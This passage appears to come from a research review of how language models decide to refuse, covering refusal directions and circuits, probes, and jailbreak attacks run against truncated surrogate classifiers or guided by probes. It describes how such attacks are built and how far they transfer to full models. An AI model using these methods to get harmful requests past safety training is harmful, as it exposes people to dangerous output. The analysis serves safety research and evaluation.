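A refusal signal can also appear during the reasoning and disappear before the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) applied a probe throughout the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the predicted refusal score dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, so a probe applied slightly earlier would have predicted refusals that the models did not give. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

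Activations still matter in these models. Removing a linear refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of activations and written reasoning in the same small DeepSeek model. Changing the activations reversed 39% of refusals when the written reasoning stayed fixed, 70% when it was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activations. The new reasoning alone preserved about half of that last effect once the activations were no longer altered.

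So the internal signal helps shape the reasoning, which then has its own influence on whether the model refuses. A surrogate could take both the prompt and the finished reasoning as input, but only the full model can generate that reasoning, so much of the compute saved by using a fraction of the layers would be lost.

### Answers between refusal and compliance

The hypothesis also assumes that every request ends in either compliance or refusal. OpenAI moved away from this assumption when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to refuse makes safety depend on the prompt's apparent intent. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

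Safe-completion training instead judges the answer. The model first learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general and safe information, and refusing with a suggestion of something else. Reinforcement learning then scores the answer as

reward = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. To take some invented numbers, a dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 earns nothing, a bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a useful general overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to avoid both harmful detail and unnecessary refusal.

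Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other version on harmless and openly malicious requests.

The rule *R* labels each answer as refusal or compliance, and neither label fits a safe overview well. If *R* labels the overview as compliance, a model that behaved as intended appears to have been jailbroken. If *R* labels it as refusal, the surrogate has to learn where general information ends and dangerous detail begins, and that difference may depend on a sentence the model has not yet written when the surrogate makes its prediction.

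Models trained for safe completion still refuse requests that they can't safely fulfil even in part, and OpenAI's policy is to refuse when a user clearly states that they intend to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps the refusal boundary but makes responses to the refused requests more constructive. A surrogate could approximate this smaller boundary, or a head could predict which of the three kinds of response the model will choose. Neither would cover an answer that begins as a safe overview and then includes too much detail.

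Unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, fits the division between refusing and complying even less well. If it succeeds, the model might try to help with a harmful request but produce nothing useful. Getting a harmful request past a refusal classifier would gain an attacker little, because the protection doesn't depend on refusal.

### Refusal before alignment

Some of the mechanism of refusal also seems to exist before alignment. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) starts from the observation that base models refuse some harmful requests. On one benchmark, the base version of Llama-3-8B refused 48.0% of requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35.2%, and Mistral-7B refused 15.6%.

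The researchers looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the other candidate neurons. They kept the model's weights fixed and learned which candidates to switch on or off. They favored selections that were small, produced refusals on their own, and left the model complying with harmful requests when switched off. In each model, the final selection contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons.

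With only these neurons switched on, all three models refused every harmful request in the benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a component that refused every request, harmful or not, would have got the same score. Yu and colleagues selected the neurons by training on examples of refusals, and the isolated circuit refused at least twice as often as the model it came from.

The removal experiment is more convincing, because it concerns refusals the base models already produced. On a second benchmark, switching off the circuit reduced refusals to between 0% and 0.63%. Llama's harmful compliance rose from 48.4% to 91.2%, and removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The search had explicitly favoured circuits whose removal led to compliance, but the result held on requests outside its training data.

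The claim that alignment builds the safety classifier needs qualifying. Zhou and colleagues found that base models already recognise harmful requests, and *SafeEvo* adds that they have a weak ability to act on this recognition. Alignment appears to strengthen and reorganise that ability. As Yu and colleagues aligned Llama, the overlap between circuits at successive checkpoints fell gradually from 98% to 78%, and the later circuits overlapped with the original one by only about 60%. Li and colleagues saw no noticeable gap in base models, but their similarity measure could easily miss the effect of such a small circuit.

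Separate searches at the same stage of training also found different circuits, which overlapped by an average of only 26%. In the base models, removing one circuit stopped almost all refusals, which would not be expected if the others could substitute for it. The circuits may share an essential part, or removing one may disrupt the others. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' definition allows for more than one such circuit, but the result makes it harder to describe the safety classifier as a single component with a fixed location.

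## How closely a surrogate agrees with the full model

To test whether a candidate surrogate reproduces the full model's decisions, researchers run the model on a set of prompts, label each answer as refusal or compliance, and count how often the candidate predicts that label from the prompt alone. The result depends heavily on which prompts they choose. On most prompts, a detector of harmful requests would make the same predictions as an exact copy of the safety classifier.

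### Models and prompts

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran their main experiments on four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Gemma 1. They used two sets of prompts. One combines the 520 unsafe requests in the widely used AdvBench collection with 520 safe prompts. The other contains 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark whose prompts tend to sound dangerous even though a model should answer them.

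A well-aligned model refuses nearly all of the unsafe AdvBench requests and answers nearly all of the safe prompts, so high agreement on this set doesn't distinguish a candidate that captures the model's decision to refuse from one that only recognizes harm.

OR-Bench is more demanding in this respect. Llama 2 refused 707 of the 1,000 prompts, so a detector that correctly classified them as harmless would disagree with the model most of the time. A candidate that agrees with Llama 2 here must have learned something closer to the model's own refusal behaviour, although a head that only reacts to alarming words might also agree fairly often.

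### What an F1 score measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of prompts on which the candidate and the model match. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report the F1 score instead, which concentrates on refusals. Let *H* be the number of hits (the candidate predicts a refusal and the model refuses), *M* the number of misses (the candidate predicts compliance but the model refuses), and *A* the number of false alarms (the candidate predicts a refusal but the model complies). Precision, *H*/(*H* + *A*), is the share of predicted refusals that are real. Recall, *H*/(*H* + *M*), is the share of real refusals that the candidate predicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

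F1 = 2*H* / (2*H* + *M* + *A*)

With 42 hits, 8 misses and 10 false alarms, precision is 42/52, or 0.81, and recall is 42/50, or 0.84. F1 is 84/102, or 0.82.

The F1 formula doesn't count prompts on which both systems comply. If this test also included 40 such prompts, the candidate would match the model on 82 of 100. With 940 of them, it would match on 982 of 1,000, but F1 would still be 0.82. Adding easy harmless prompts therefore can't inflate F1. However, if the model refuses most of the test prompts, a candidate can score well by predicting refusal every time.

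Suppose the model refuses a share *p* of the prompts. A predictor that always answers "refusal" has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Among predictors that ignore the prompt, one that always predicts refusal has the highest F1 on average. A predictor that predicts refusal at random with probability *q* still has precision *p*, but its recall falls to *q*. Its F1 is therefore about 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), which increases with *q*.

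| Share of prompts the model refuses | F1 from always predicting refusal |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.80 |
| 70.7% (Llama 2 on OR-Bench) | 0.83 |
| 81.8% | 0.90 |

An F1 score of 0.8 can therefore be a real achievement or no achievement at all, depending on how often the model refuses.

### Ordinary prompts

Candidates with as little as 20% of the model's layers exceeded an F1 score of 0.8 on prompts without jailbreak modifications. This is the study's best-known result and the main evidence for calling the safety classifier compact.

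On the AdvBench set, where a well-aligned model refuses about half of the prompts, a score of 0.8 is clearly better than the blind score of 0.67. But a candidate with an F1 of 0.8 and equal numbers of misses and false alarms still misclassifies about one prompt in five. Zhou and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers, so 0.8 is not a high standard for a set where the model refuses almost exactly the harmful prompts.

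The threshold means even less for Llama 2 on OR-Bench, where always predicting refusal gives an F1 of 0.83, higher than that of a candidate that scored 0.81. A score well above 0.83 can also mislead. For example, a candidate with 650 hits, 57 misses and 100 false alarms on these 1,000 prompts would have an F1 of 0.89, but would recognise only 193 of the 293 prompts that Llama 2 answered.

Cohen's κ, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, makes the difference visible. It is

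κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what one would expect if the candidate predicted refusal just as often but without regard to the prompt. A predictor that always answers "refusal" scores 0. The imaginary OR-Bench candidate matches Llama 2 on 84.3% of prompts, compared with about 60.4% expected by chance, so κ is 0.60. The earlier example with 42 hits, 8 misses, 10 false alarms and 40 shared decisions to comply has a lower F1, 0.82, but a slightly higher κ of 0.64. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between models that refuse at different rates, and the same goes for comparing AdvBench with OR-Bench.

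Which layers the small candidates include also matters. In Llama 2, a candidate with 20% of the layers has about the first six, and Li and colleagues placed that model's safety layers at 6 to 14. The candidate would contain almost none of the safety layers, so its agreement with the full model must come mainly from information available before them. The obvious source is the ability to recognize harmful content, which models already have before alignment.

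### From one dataset to another

A candidate might also agree with the model because its head has learned how one particular dataset is written. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues checked for this by testing heads on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and the candidates then needed more layers to do equally well. For Gemma 1, candidates reached an F1 of 0.9 with about 20% of the layers when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, but needed about 50% when they came from different ones.

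This supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. A signal that applies to both datasets seems to exist by the middle of Gemma 1, since adding layers wouldn't have helped much if the heads had learned only the style of one dataset. In the earlier layers, the head apparently relies more on features that happen to predict refusal in one dataset. A surrogate that has to work on unfamiliar prompts probably needs about half of the model rather than a fifth.

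Some of the drop in F1 may come from a misplaced cut-off rather than a wrong signal. A linear head predicts refusal when *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero. Suppose that in training this value is about 0.5 for refused prompts and −0.5 for answered ones. If the new dataset's wording lowers every value by 1, refused prompts get −0.5 and answered ones −1.5, so the head predicts compliance for all of them and F1 drops to 0. The head still ranks every refused prompt above every answered one, and adjusting *b* would restore perfect agreement. A low F1 can therefore result from either a shift like this or a head that has learned the wrong signal. The difference matters for an attack because changing *b* doesn't change the direction of the head's gradient.

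### Models with weaker agreement

The results were weaker for Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr RMU, three models outside the main experiments. Zephyr RMU is a chat model that researchers modified with unlearning, which can make an answer useless without turning it into a refusal. A candidate classifier can't learn a clean boundary between refusal and compliance if the full model doesn't have one.

F1 also depends on how often the model refuses. If a candidate's misses and false alarms each make up 5% of the prompts, F1 is 0.90 when the model refuses half of the prompts but 0.75 when it refuses a fifth, because the errors are then larger relative to the number of hits. A model with light safety training could therefore have a lower F1 even if its candidate made no more mistakes than the others.

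Of the three models, Llama 3.1 is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 3, its close predecessor, activations at the last marker grouped by whether the model refused, from the early layers onwards. One would expect a model with this pattern to give good surrogates at small candidate sizes.

### Errors in the labels

All of these scores compare the candidate with a label, and the label may not match what the model did. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selectively, uses the same refusal detector as Noirot Ferrand and colleagues but adds a check for refusals that the detector missed. If the detector finds a refusal, that result is final. If it finds none, a larger language model reads the prompt and the answer and decides instead.

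Automatic labelling seems to miss refusals more often than it wrongly flags compliant answers. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models as refusal or compliance. They agreed on 90.5% of them (κ = 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion. A simple search for stock refusal phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly, but wrongly flagged only about 4 of the 106 compliant answers. GPT-4o missed about 10 refusals and wrongly flagged about 2 compliant answers. Neither method is the detector from the surrogate study, so these figures don't give its error rate, but they suggest that even people disagree about some answers.

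Such errors limit the score that a perfect surrogate could reach. Suppose the model refuses 500 of 1,000 prompts and the detector misses 50 of those refusals. A surrogate that predicted the model's real decision every time would have 450 true positives and 50 false positives, for an F1 of 0.95. A head trained on these labels might instead learn to imitate the detector's mistakes, which would raise its score but make it agree less with the model's real behaviour.

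Some answers are hard to classify under any rule that allows only compliance or refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels answers as comply, refuse or ambiguous, and uses the last label for cases such as a request for clarification. Under its written criteria, an answer that gives harmful content after a disclaimer counts as compliance, and one in which the model adopts a jailbreak persona but produces only mild content counts as refusal. A detector that reacted mainly to the disclaimer would record a successful jailbreak as a refusal.

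### Labels of harm and labels of refusal

Two papers from May 2026 appear to report even stronger evidence that refusal can be read from a model's internals, but their labels follow the harmfulness of the prompt much more closely than the labels used by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues.

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained a probe after every layer of three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. They found that refusal was linearly decodable well before the final layer. Their data consisted of 4,982 "refusable" prompts and 5,000 "compliant" ones. Each prompt's label came from its dataset, not from the model's answer, so the correct label for a refusable prompt was refusal even if the model answered it.

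Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in style, so Collu and colleagues had a language model rewrite refusable requests in the style of compliant ones, and vice versa. They also grouped prompts with similar meanings and kept each group together when splitting the data, so that a probe couldn't succeed on a test prompt by having memorised a near-copy from training. These steps make it less likely that the probes detected only style or memorised topics, but they don't help to separate harm from refusal, because a harmful request is still harmful after it is rewritten.

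Collu and colleagues compared layers on the same test prompts that they used to report accuracy, so they treat the best layer's accuracy as a description and not as an unbiased estimate. With about 1,500 test prompts, this probably raises the figure by no more than about a percentage point. A larger reservation, which they also state, is that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

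Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, took the model's answers into account when they validated their probes. They started with 1,000 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection, and compared the harmful prompts that the model refused with the harmless ones that it answered. In Llama 2, the probes separated these two groups almost perfectly from layer 10 onwards, a little under a third of the way through the model.

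This selection removes exactly the prompts that could be used to distinguish harm from refusal. The three ways of labelling are easiest to compare case by case.

| Prompt and response | Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | Collu and colleagues | Piras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Harmful, answered | Compliance | Refusal | Left out |
| Harmless, refused | Refusal | Compliance | Left out |
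| Harmless, answered | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |

A perfect detector of harm would score 100% under either of the 2026 labelling schemes, but not under the surrogate study's labels. Near-perfect probe scores under the 2026 schemes therefore confirm that models recognise harmful requests early, as Zhou and colleagues had already found, but are little help in estimating how many layers a surrogate needs.

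*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a linear probe trained on models' actual responses to a more difficult mixture of prompts, drawn from seven public collections of jailbreaks, over-refusal tests and harmless conversations. A language model judged 2,728 of the 5,234 responses (52%) to be refusals. The probe was right on 89.19% of held-out prompts, compared with 52% for always predicting refusal.

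Labels alone can't explain the gap between 89% and near-perfect accuracy, since the models and prompts also differ, but the gap is in the expected direction. The figure may overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers split the data at random, so similar prompts could appear in both training and testing. The type of prompt also partly predicts whether the model will refuse, since models accept most harmless conversation. A probe could do very well on those prompts and much worse on jailbreaks, and a single overall accuracy would hide the difference.

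### Inputs that have already misled the model

A harm detector and a surrogate should disagree on successful jailbreaks. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attacked each full model, kept the inputs that succeeded, and measured the share that also misled each candidate. This share is a transfer rate from the model to the candidate.

The transfer rates stabilised only when candidates used more than half of the layers, although 20% was enough for an F1 of 0.8 on ordinary prompts. The first half of Llama 2 is 16 layers, which include all of Li and colleagues' safety layers and end at about where Zhou and colleagues saw refusing tokens begin to appear. The early layers still recognise jailbreak prompts as harmful, so a candidate made only of them would tend to predict refusal for those prompts.

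The contrast is some of the best evidence of what the candidates have learned. Small candidates seem mainly to recognize harm, which is enough to predict the model's decision on ordinary prompts. Candidates with more than half of the layers also include much of the computation that jailbreaks disturb, so they start to make the same mistakes as the model.

For Llama 2, the transfer rates exceeded 95%, but they are based on only 113 successful inputs in one case and 59 in the other, because Llama 2 was the hardest of the four models to jailbreak. A rate above 95% means that at least 108 of the 113 inputs, or 57 of the 59, misled a candidate. If the inputs were independent, 108 out of 113 would be compatible with a true rate between about 90% and 98%, and 57 out of 59 with one between about 88% and 99%. The uncertainty is probably greater, since inputs produced by the same kind of attack tend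 to share features.

Mislabelled answers would also have more influence in such a small sample. If the detector missed an indirect refusal, the study would count a failed attack as a success, and a candidate that correctly predicted the refusal would be marked wrong. With 59 inputs, each such mistake lowers the transfer rate by 1.7 percentage points, so some of the remaining disagreement could come from labelling errors.

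A candidate that always predicted compliance would have a transfer rate of 100%, because every input in this test led the full model to comply. This is the reverse of the blind strategy for F1. Candidates that agree with the model on ordinary prompts don't do this, but a head could still predict compliance whenever a prompt contains the strange text that many attacks add. Testing on attacked prompts that the model still refused would reveal this, because a good surrogate should predict refusal for them. Llama 2 should provide plenty of these prompts.

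A high transfer rate from the full model to the candidate also doesn't guarantee a high rate in the other direction. Suppose that 100 inputs in a large collection mislead the full model and that 96 of them also mislead the candidate, a transfer rate of 96%. If 400 inputs in the collection mislead the candidate in total, only those 96, or 24%, also mislead the full model. An attacker who works on the surrogate finds the surrogate's mistakes first, so the usefulness of the attack depends on the second percentage.

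## Whether attacks on a surrogate carry over to the full model

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attacked a surrogate built from half of Llama 2's layers. They searched for inputs that the surrogate classified as ones the full model would answer, then gave those inputs to the full model, which made the wrong decision 70% of the time. Attacking the full model directly succeeded only 22% of the time.

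An attack developed on half of the model did better than one developed on all of it, even though attacks usually become less effective when transferred to another system. The direct attack must therefore have faced some obstacle that the surrogate removed.

Llama 2 may also be an unusual case. Direct attacks already succeeded 91% of the time on one of the other three models and 94% on another, so a surrogate could add at most 9 and 6 percentage points there. Attacks from the best surrogates succeeded more than 70% of the time on at least three of the four models (Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say three in one passage and all four in another), but a rate just above 70% would be worse than the direct attack on a model where that attack reaches 94%.

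### Memory and time

The attack on the Llama 2 surrogate needed 14 GB of memory, compared with 31 GB for the full model, and took less than half the time. The memory figures are about what one would expect. Llama 2 has roughly 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at two bytes each, and half of the layers take up a little under 7 GB. The remaining 17 GB for the full model and 7 GB for the surrogate are presumably working memory, since the search has to keep activations from every layer to calculate a gradient. Working memory fell by more than half, perhaps because the surrogate also skips the model's output step, which computes a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

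These figures leave out some of the compute. Someone who builds a surrogate also has to run the full model on the training prompts to get the labels, and again on the finished inputs to find out which ones work. Both steps take little compute compared with the search, and the same surrogate can be used for many attacks.

Choosing the candidate size with little testing is harder. Transfer peaked at about 60% of the layers for three of the four models, but Noirot Ferrand and colleagues learned this only by building candidates of many sizes and testing the resulting inputs on the full models. An attacker who guessed 60% would have done well on those three, but the guess might be wrong for a new model.

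### A different goal for the search

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change of goal. The goal of the direct attack is to make a fixed affirmative opening more probable, while the goal of the attack on the surrogate is to cause misclassification, regardless of the words the model might use to comply.

The two goals can lead to opposite rankings of the same inputs. Suppose that with input A the model complies 90% of the time, in many different ways, but uses the chosen opening only 0.4% of the time. With input B it uses the chosen opening 2% of the time and refuses otherwise. A is the better jailbreak, but a search for the opening would rank B higher. A search for misclassification would rank A higher if the surrogate predicts refusal accurately.

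This is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the attack on the surrogate also works through half as many layers.

| | The search aims at a fixed opening | The search aims at misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers of Llama 2 | 22% (the direct attack) | A candidate with every layer |
| First 16 layers | Unavailable, since these layers alone don't write answers | 70% (the surrogate) |

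Testing a candidate with every layer would separate the effect of the new goal from the effect of using fewer layers. If inputs built against it misled the full model about 70% of the time, nearly all of the improvement would be due to the new goal. If they did so about 22% of the time, the improvement would be due to the smaller number of layers.

The peak near 60% suggests that depth matters as well. The goal is the same for all the candidates, so it can't explain why attacks on candidates larger than those at the peak transferred less well. The further transfer falls between the peak and full depth, the less the goal explains. If attacks on a full-depth candidate still did much better than 22%, most of Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' explanation would hold.

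There are at least two possible reasons for the decline. The silhouette scores fell in the later layers, which suggests that much of the activation there concerns the content of the answer, and a head trained on those layers may pick up some of that content. The search may also get harder with depth. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing one token with another is a large one, and the gradient's estimate is likely to become less reliable as the change passes through more layers. If so, a shallow classifier is easier to attack whatever the goal.

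However, an easier search can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest candidates should be the easiest to search and they didn't transfer best. Sixty percent of Llama 2 is about 19 layers, which include all of the safety layers Li and colleagues located and the first few layers in which Zhou and colleagues saw refusing tokens. The rise in transfer up to that point is evidence that the surrogate needs to contain some of the computation behind refusal. This is better evidence than agreement on ordinary prompts, because attacks on a head that had learned only a correlated signal would rarely transfer.

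The 22% also comes from one search method with one budget, so it doesn't measure how robust Llama 2 is. A better or longer direct attack might close some of the gap.

### What the two percentages count

The 70% and 22% figures are only comparable if they have the same denominator. An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of requests attacked. A transfer rate instead divides by the number of inputs made against the surrogate, or sometimes only by those the surrogate misclassified, which excludes every request for which the search on the surrogate failed.

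The 22% seems to be an attack success rate over all the harmful requests. One of the two sets of inputs that succeeded against Llama 2 contained 113 inputs, which is 21.7% of the 520 unsafe requests in AdvBench. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also call the 70% an attack success rate, which suggests that the two figures are comparable.

The conclusion would probably hold even if the 70% covered only inputs that had already misled the surrogate. If the search on the surrogate succeeds for a share *s* of requests, the attack jailbreaks the full model on 0.70 × *s* of all requests, which equals 22% when *s* is about 31%. The surrogate attack would lose its advantage only if it failed to fool the surrogate on more than two-thirds of requests. That would be surprising, because the search uses the surrogate's own score and can follow its gradient.

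Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 520 requests, the 95% margins for both figures would be about ±4 percentage points. With 100 requests, they would be ±8 or 9 points, and the gap between the figures would still be wide.

### Missing refusals and harmful answers

In these experiments, an attack on a harmful request counts as a success if the refusal detector finds no refusal in the answer. The detector doesn't check whether the answer is harmful or useful, or even whether it concerns the request. If the model misinterprets the attacked prompt and writes a harmless paragraph about something else, the attack still counts as a success.

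Souly, Lu and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024 because of this problem. It gives an answer the score

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two quantities run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. An answer that complies in vague and unconvincing terms, with 0.2 for each quality, scores 0.2, and a detailed and convincing one scores close to 1. A refusal detector would record both compliant answers as full successes. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so the empty successes aren't a rare accident.

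This gap may affect the surrogate attack more than the direct one. The direct attack targets a fixed opening that usually restates the request, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task, so a model that produces it has at least started on the right topic. The surrogate attack aims only for misclassification, which doesn't require the model to stay on topic. An attacker can make the surrogate predict compliance by making the request look harmless, but if the full model also interprets the request as harmless, it may answer a different question from the one the attacker asked.

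The detector's mistakes could also inflate the surrogate attack's measured success. If the head learns to reproduce them, the search may move towards prompts that produce refusals the detector misses and counts as successes. A direct attack is less prone to this error because it doesn't use the detector during the search.

The surrogate attack's advantage on Llama 2 is probably real despite these problems, although its size is uncertain. Even if all of the direct attack's successes (22% of requests) were truly harmful, the surrogate attack (70%) would match it if about 31% of its own successes were. As a harsher case with invented numbers, suppose that the 70% covers only the 80% of requests for which the search fooled the surrogate, and that 60% of the apparent successes are truly harmful. The surrogate attack would then produce harmful answers to about 34% of requests, still more than the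 direct attack's 22%.

The weaker definition of success is mostly adequate for testing the hypothesis about a safety classifier, because that hypothesis concerns whether the model refuses or complies. It is inadequate as a measure of danger. A judge that rates harmfulness would be more informative, but such judges also make mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues call them "a coin flip for safety" in the title of a 2026 paper, which *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) cites.

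### A probe as a guide to a search

In their May 2026 study, Collu and colleagues used a judge of harmfulness and a different attack. They started from AutoDAN, an automated method that rewords a jailbreak prompt in many ways, scores each version by the probability that the model's response begins with a fixed affirmative opening, and bases the next round on the best versions. Collu and colleagues replaced this score with the output of a probe partway through the model, so that the versions with the lowest predicted chance of refusal scored highest. Scoring therefore did not require the model's remaining layers.

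In every round, the full model answers the highest-scoring versions and a language model judges the answers, and the search stops when one succeeds. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues instead tested whether inputs finished on a surrogate work on the full model. In this search, the probe only has to rank promising versions highly, and the attack can succeed even if most of the top-ranked versions fail.

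The judge, GPT-5-mini, counted an answer as a success if it provided harmful information or was starting to when it reached the length limit. This test is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is. One person labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 98 of the labels matched. That agreement is high, but a second person might have labelled some answers differently.

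The targets were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and Qwen-3.6-27B, and each attack used 100 harmful requests. Qwen3Guard is a slightly strange choice because it belongs to a family built for content moderation. The original jailbreak prompt, without any search, succeeded on 34% of requests for Llama, 4% for Qwen3Guard and none for Qwen-3.6-27B. AutoDAN raised these rates to 100%, 87% and 89%.

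In the reversed runs, Collu and colleagues inverted the score so that the search favoured the versions the linear probe rated most likely to cause a refusal.

| Model | Layer of the probe | Probe accuracy | Attack success | Attack success with the score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B (28 layers) | 1 | 88.9% | 96% | 96% |
| | 2 | 89.9% | 99% | not run |
| | 10 | 99.3% | 96% | 96% |
| | 14 | 99.0% | 92% | 99% |
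| Qwen, 4B (36 layers) | 1 | 89.0% | 93% | 92% |
| | 2 | 90.3% | 92% | not run |
| | 10 | 97.3% | 84% | not run |
| | 17 | 99.2% | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen, 27B (64 layers) | 1 | 88.2% | 32% | not run |
| | 10 | 96.7% | 82% | not run |
| | 32 | 99.5% | 73% | not run |

### Reversing the score

Reversing the probe's score made almost no difference to the attack's success on the small models, though it should have ruined the attack if the probe had been responsible for that success. Collu and colleagues also tested small neural networks as probes, which gives six pairs of runs on the Llama model and four on the smaller Qwen model. The average success rate on Llama was 94.8% with the normal score and 95.3% with the reversed one, compared with 89.5% and 89.8% on Qwen.

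Collu and colleagues write that the differences on Llama were at most 0.05, but their tables show that with the linear probe at layer 14, success rose from 92% to 99% when the search used the reversed score. Two of the four differences on Qwen were also seven points, in opposite directions. A difference between 8 failures and 1 failure in 100 attempts would look meaningful on its own, but one such result among ten comparisons isn't very surprising. Because the reversed score did better, this result also doesn't support the claim that the probe's score helped the attack.

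The search itself evidently did most of the work. A small calculation shows how a search can succeed with a useless score. If each version that reaches the full model has a chance *q* of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* versions works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 5% and *n* = 50, this is 92%. A good score raises *q*, but with enough attempts the final success rate is close to 100% anyway, so it can't be used to tell whether the score is good.

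The number of rounds before success is a more sensitive measure, because a better guide should find a working version sooner. On Llama, AutoDAN's successful attacks took an average of 7.9 rounds, while those with linear probes averaged between 8.6 and 10.4. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so these differences mean little, but they don't suggest that the probes sped up the search.

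Two effects may also have cancelled out. Versions that the probe scored as harmless may have blurred the request, so the model answered without providing anything harmful and the judge recorded a failure. Versions with a high predicted risk of refusal may have kept the request clear, so they worked better when the model did answer. The reversed runs don't show whether this happened or the probe simply made no difference.

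### The larger model

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was harder to jailbreak, and success depended on which layer the probes used. The search succeeded on only 28% to 32% of requests when guided by probes at the first layer, but on 79% to 82% with probes at layer 10. The original AutoDAN succeeded on 89%.

With 100 requests, the standard error of a success rate *r* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/100), and the 95% margin is about twice that.

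| Success rate | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 4.7 points | ±9 points |
| 82% | 3.8 points | ±8 points |
| 89% | 3.1 points | ±6 points |

The difference between 32% and 82% is about eight times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The difference between 82% and 89% is only 1.4 times its standard error, so we can't tell from these data whether the probe at layer 10 did worse than AutoDAN's usual score. The difference between the linear probes at layers 10 and 32, which scored 82% and 73%, is also too small to show which was better. With the small neural networks, the deeper layer scored higher, with 82% at layer 29 and 79% at layer 10. Any claim the researchers make about the best depth for this model is therefore tentative, except that the first layer fails.

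Collu and colleagues call layer 10 an intermediate layer, but the model has 64 layers, so layer 10 is less than a sixth of the way through. The probes nearest the middle are at layers 29 and 32. They say they chose layer 10 for practical reasons and couldn't test every layer. Their result doesn't confirm or contradict the peak near 60% for surrogates, because they tested no layer beyond the halfway point.

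They also didn't run the reversed score on this model, where it would have been most informative. The failure at layer 1 partly substitutes for that test, because it shows that not just any score works. But a poor score can be worse than none, for example if it consistently favours versions that have lost the part of the prompt that makes it work. A run with random scores would measure how often the search succeeds without a useful score. If that rate were near 30%, the probe at layer 10 would account for about 50 percentage points of the attack's success rate, and if it were 60%, for about 20.

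This experiment also gives some evidence about whether the goal of the search matters. Like Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, Collu and colleagues replaced a fixed opening with a prediction of refusal and used fewer layers. On the 27-billion-parameter model, these changes did not increase success. On the smaller Qwen model, some probes did better than AutoDAN, but so did the reversed probes. If a fixed opening were a serious handicap in general, dropping it would be expected to help here. However, the two attacks use their scores differently. AutoDAN only ranks finished prompts, while a gradient-based attack uses the score to work out how to improve a prompt, so changing the goal could help a gradient-based attack much more.

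The linear probe at layer 10 cut the average time to create and score the versions in each round by 72%, from 17.4 to 4.8 seconds. It cut the average time for a whole attack by only 13%, from 868 to 754 seconds, because the full model still has to write answers for the judge. The standard deviations were 722 and 534 seconds, so the 13% reduction could be due to chance. The probe at layer 1 was the fastest per round but among the slowest overall, at 1,176 seconds, because most of its attacks failed and used up their entire budget. On the Llama model, every version of the attack that used a probe took longer on average than AutoDAN.

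### Accurate probes and useful ones

Collu and colleagues at first intended to choose the layer by probe accuracy, but concluded that accuracy was a weak criterion. On the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy did separate the first layer from the others, but the linear probe with 99.5% accuracy had a lower success rate than the one with 96.7%. On the two small models, the least accurate probes did as well as the most accurate ones or slightly better, and used a fraction of the compute.

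Part of the reason is that accuracy hardly varied. Every linear probe in the first half scored between 98.5% and 99.5% from layer 16 of the large model onwards. Probes could also score well just by detecting harm.

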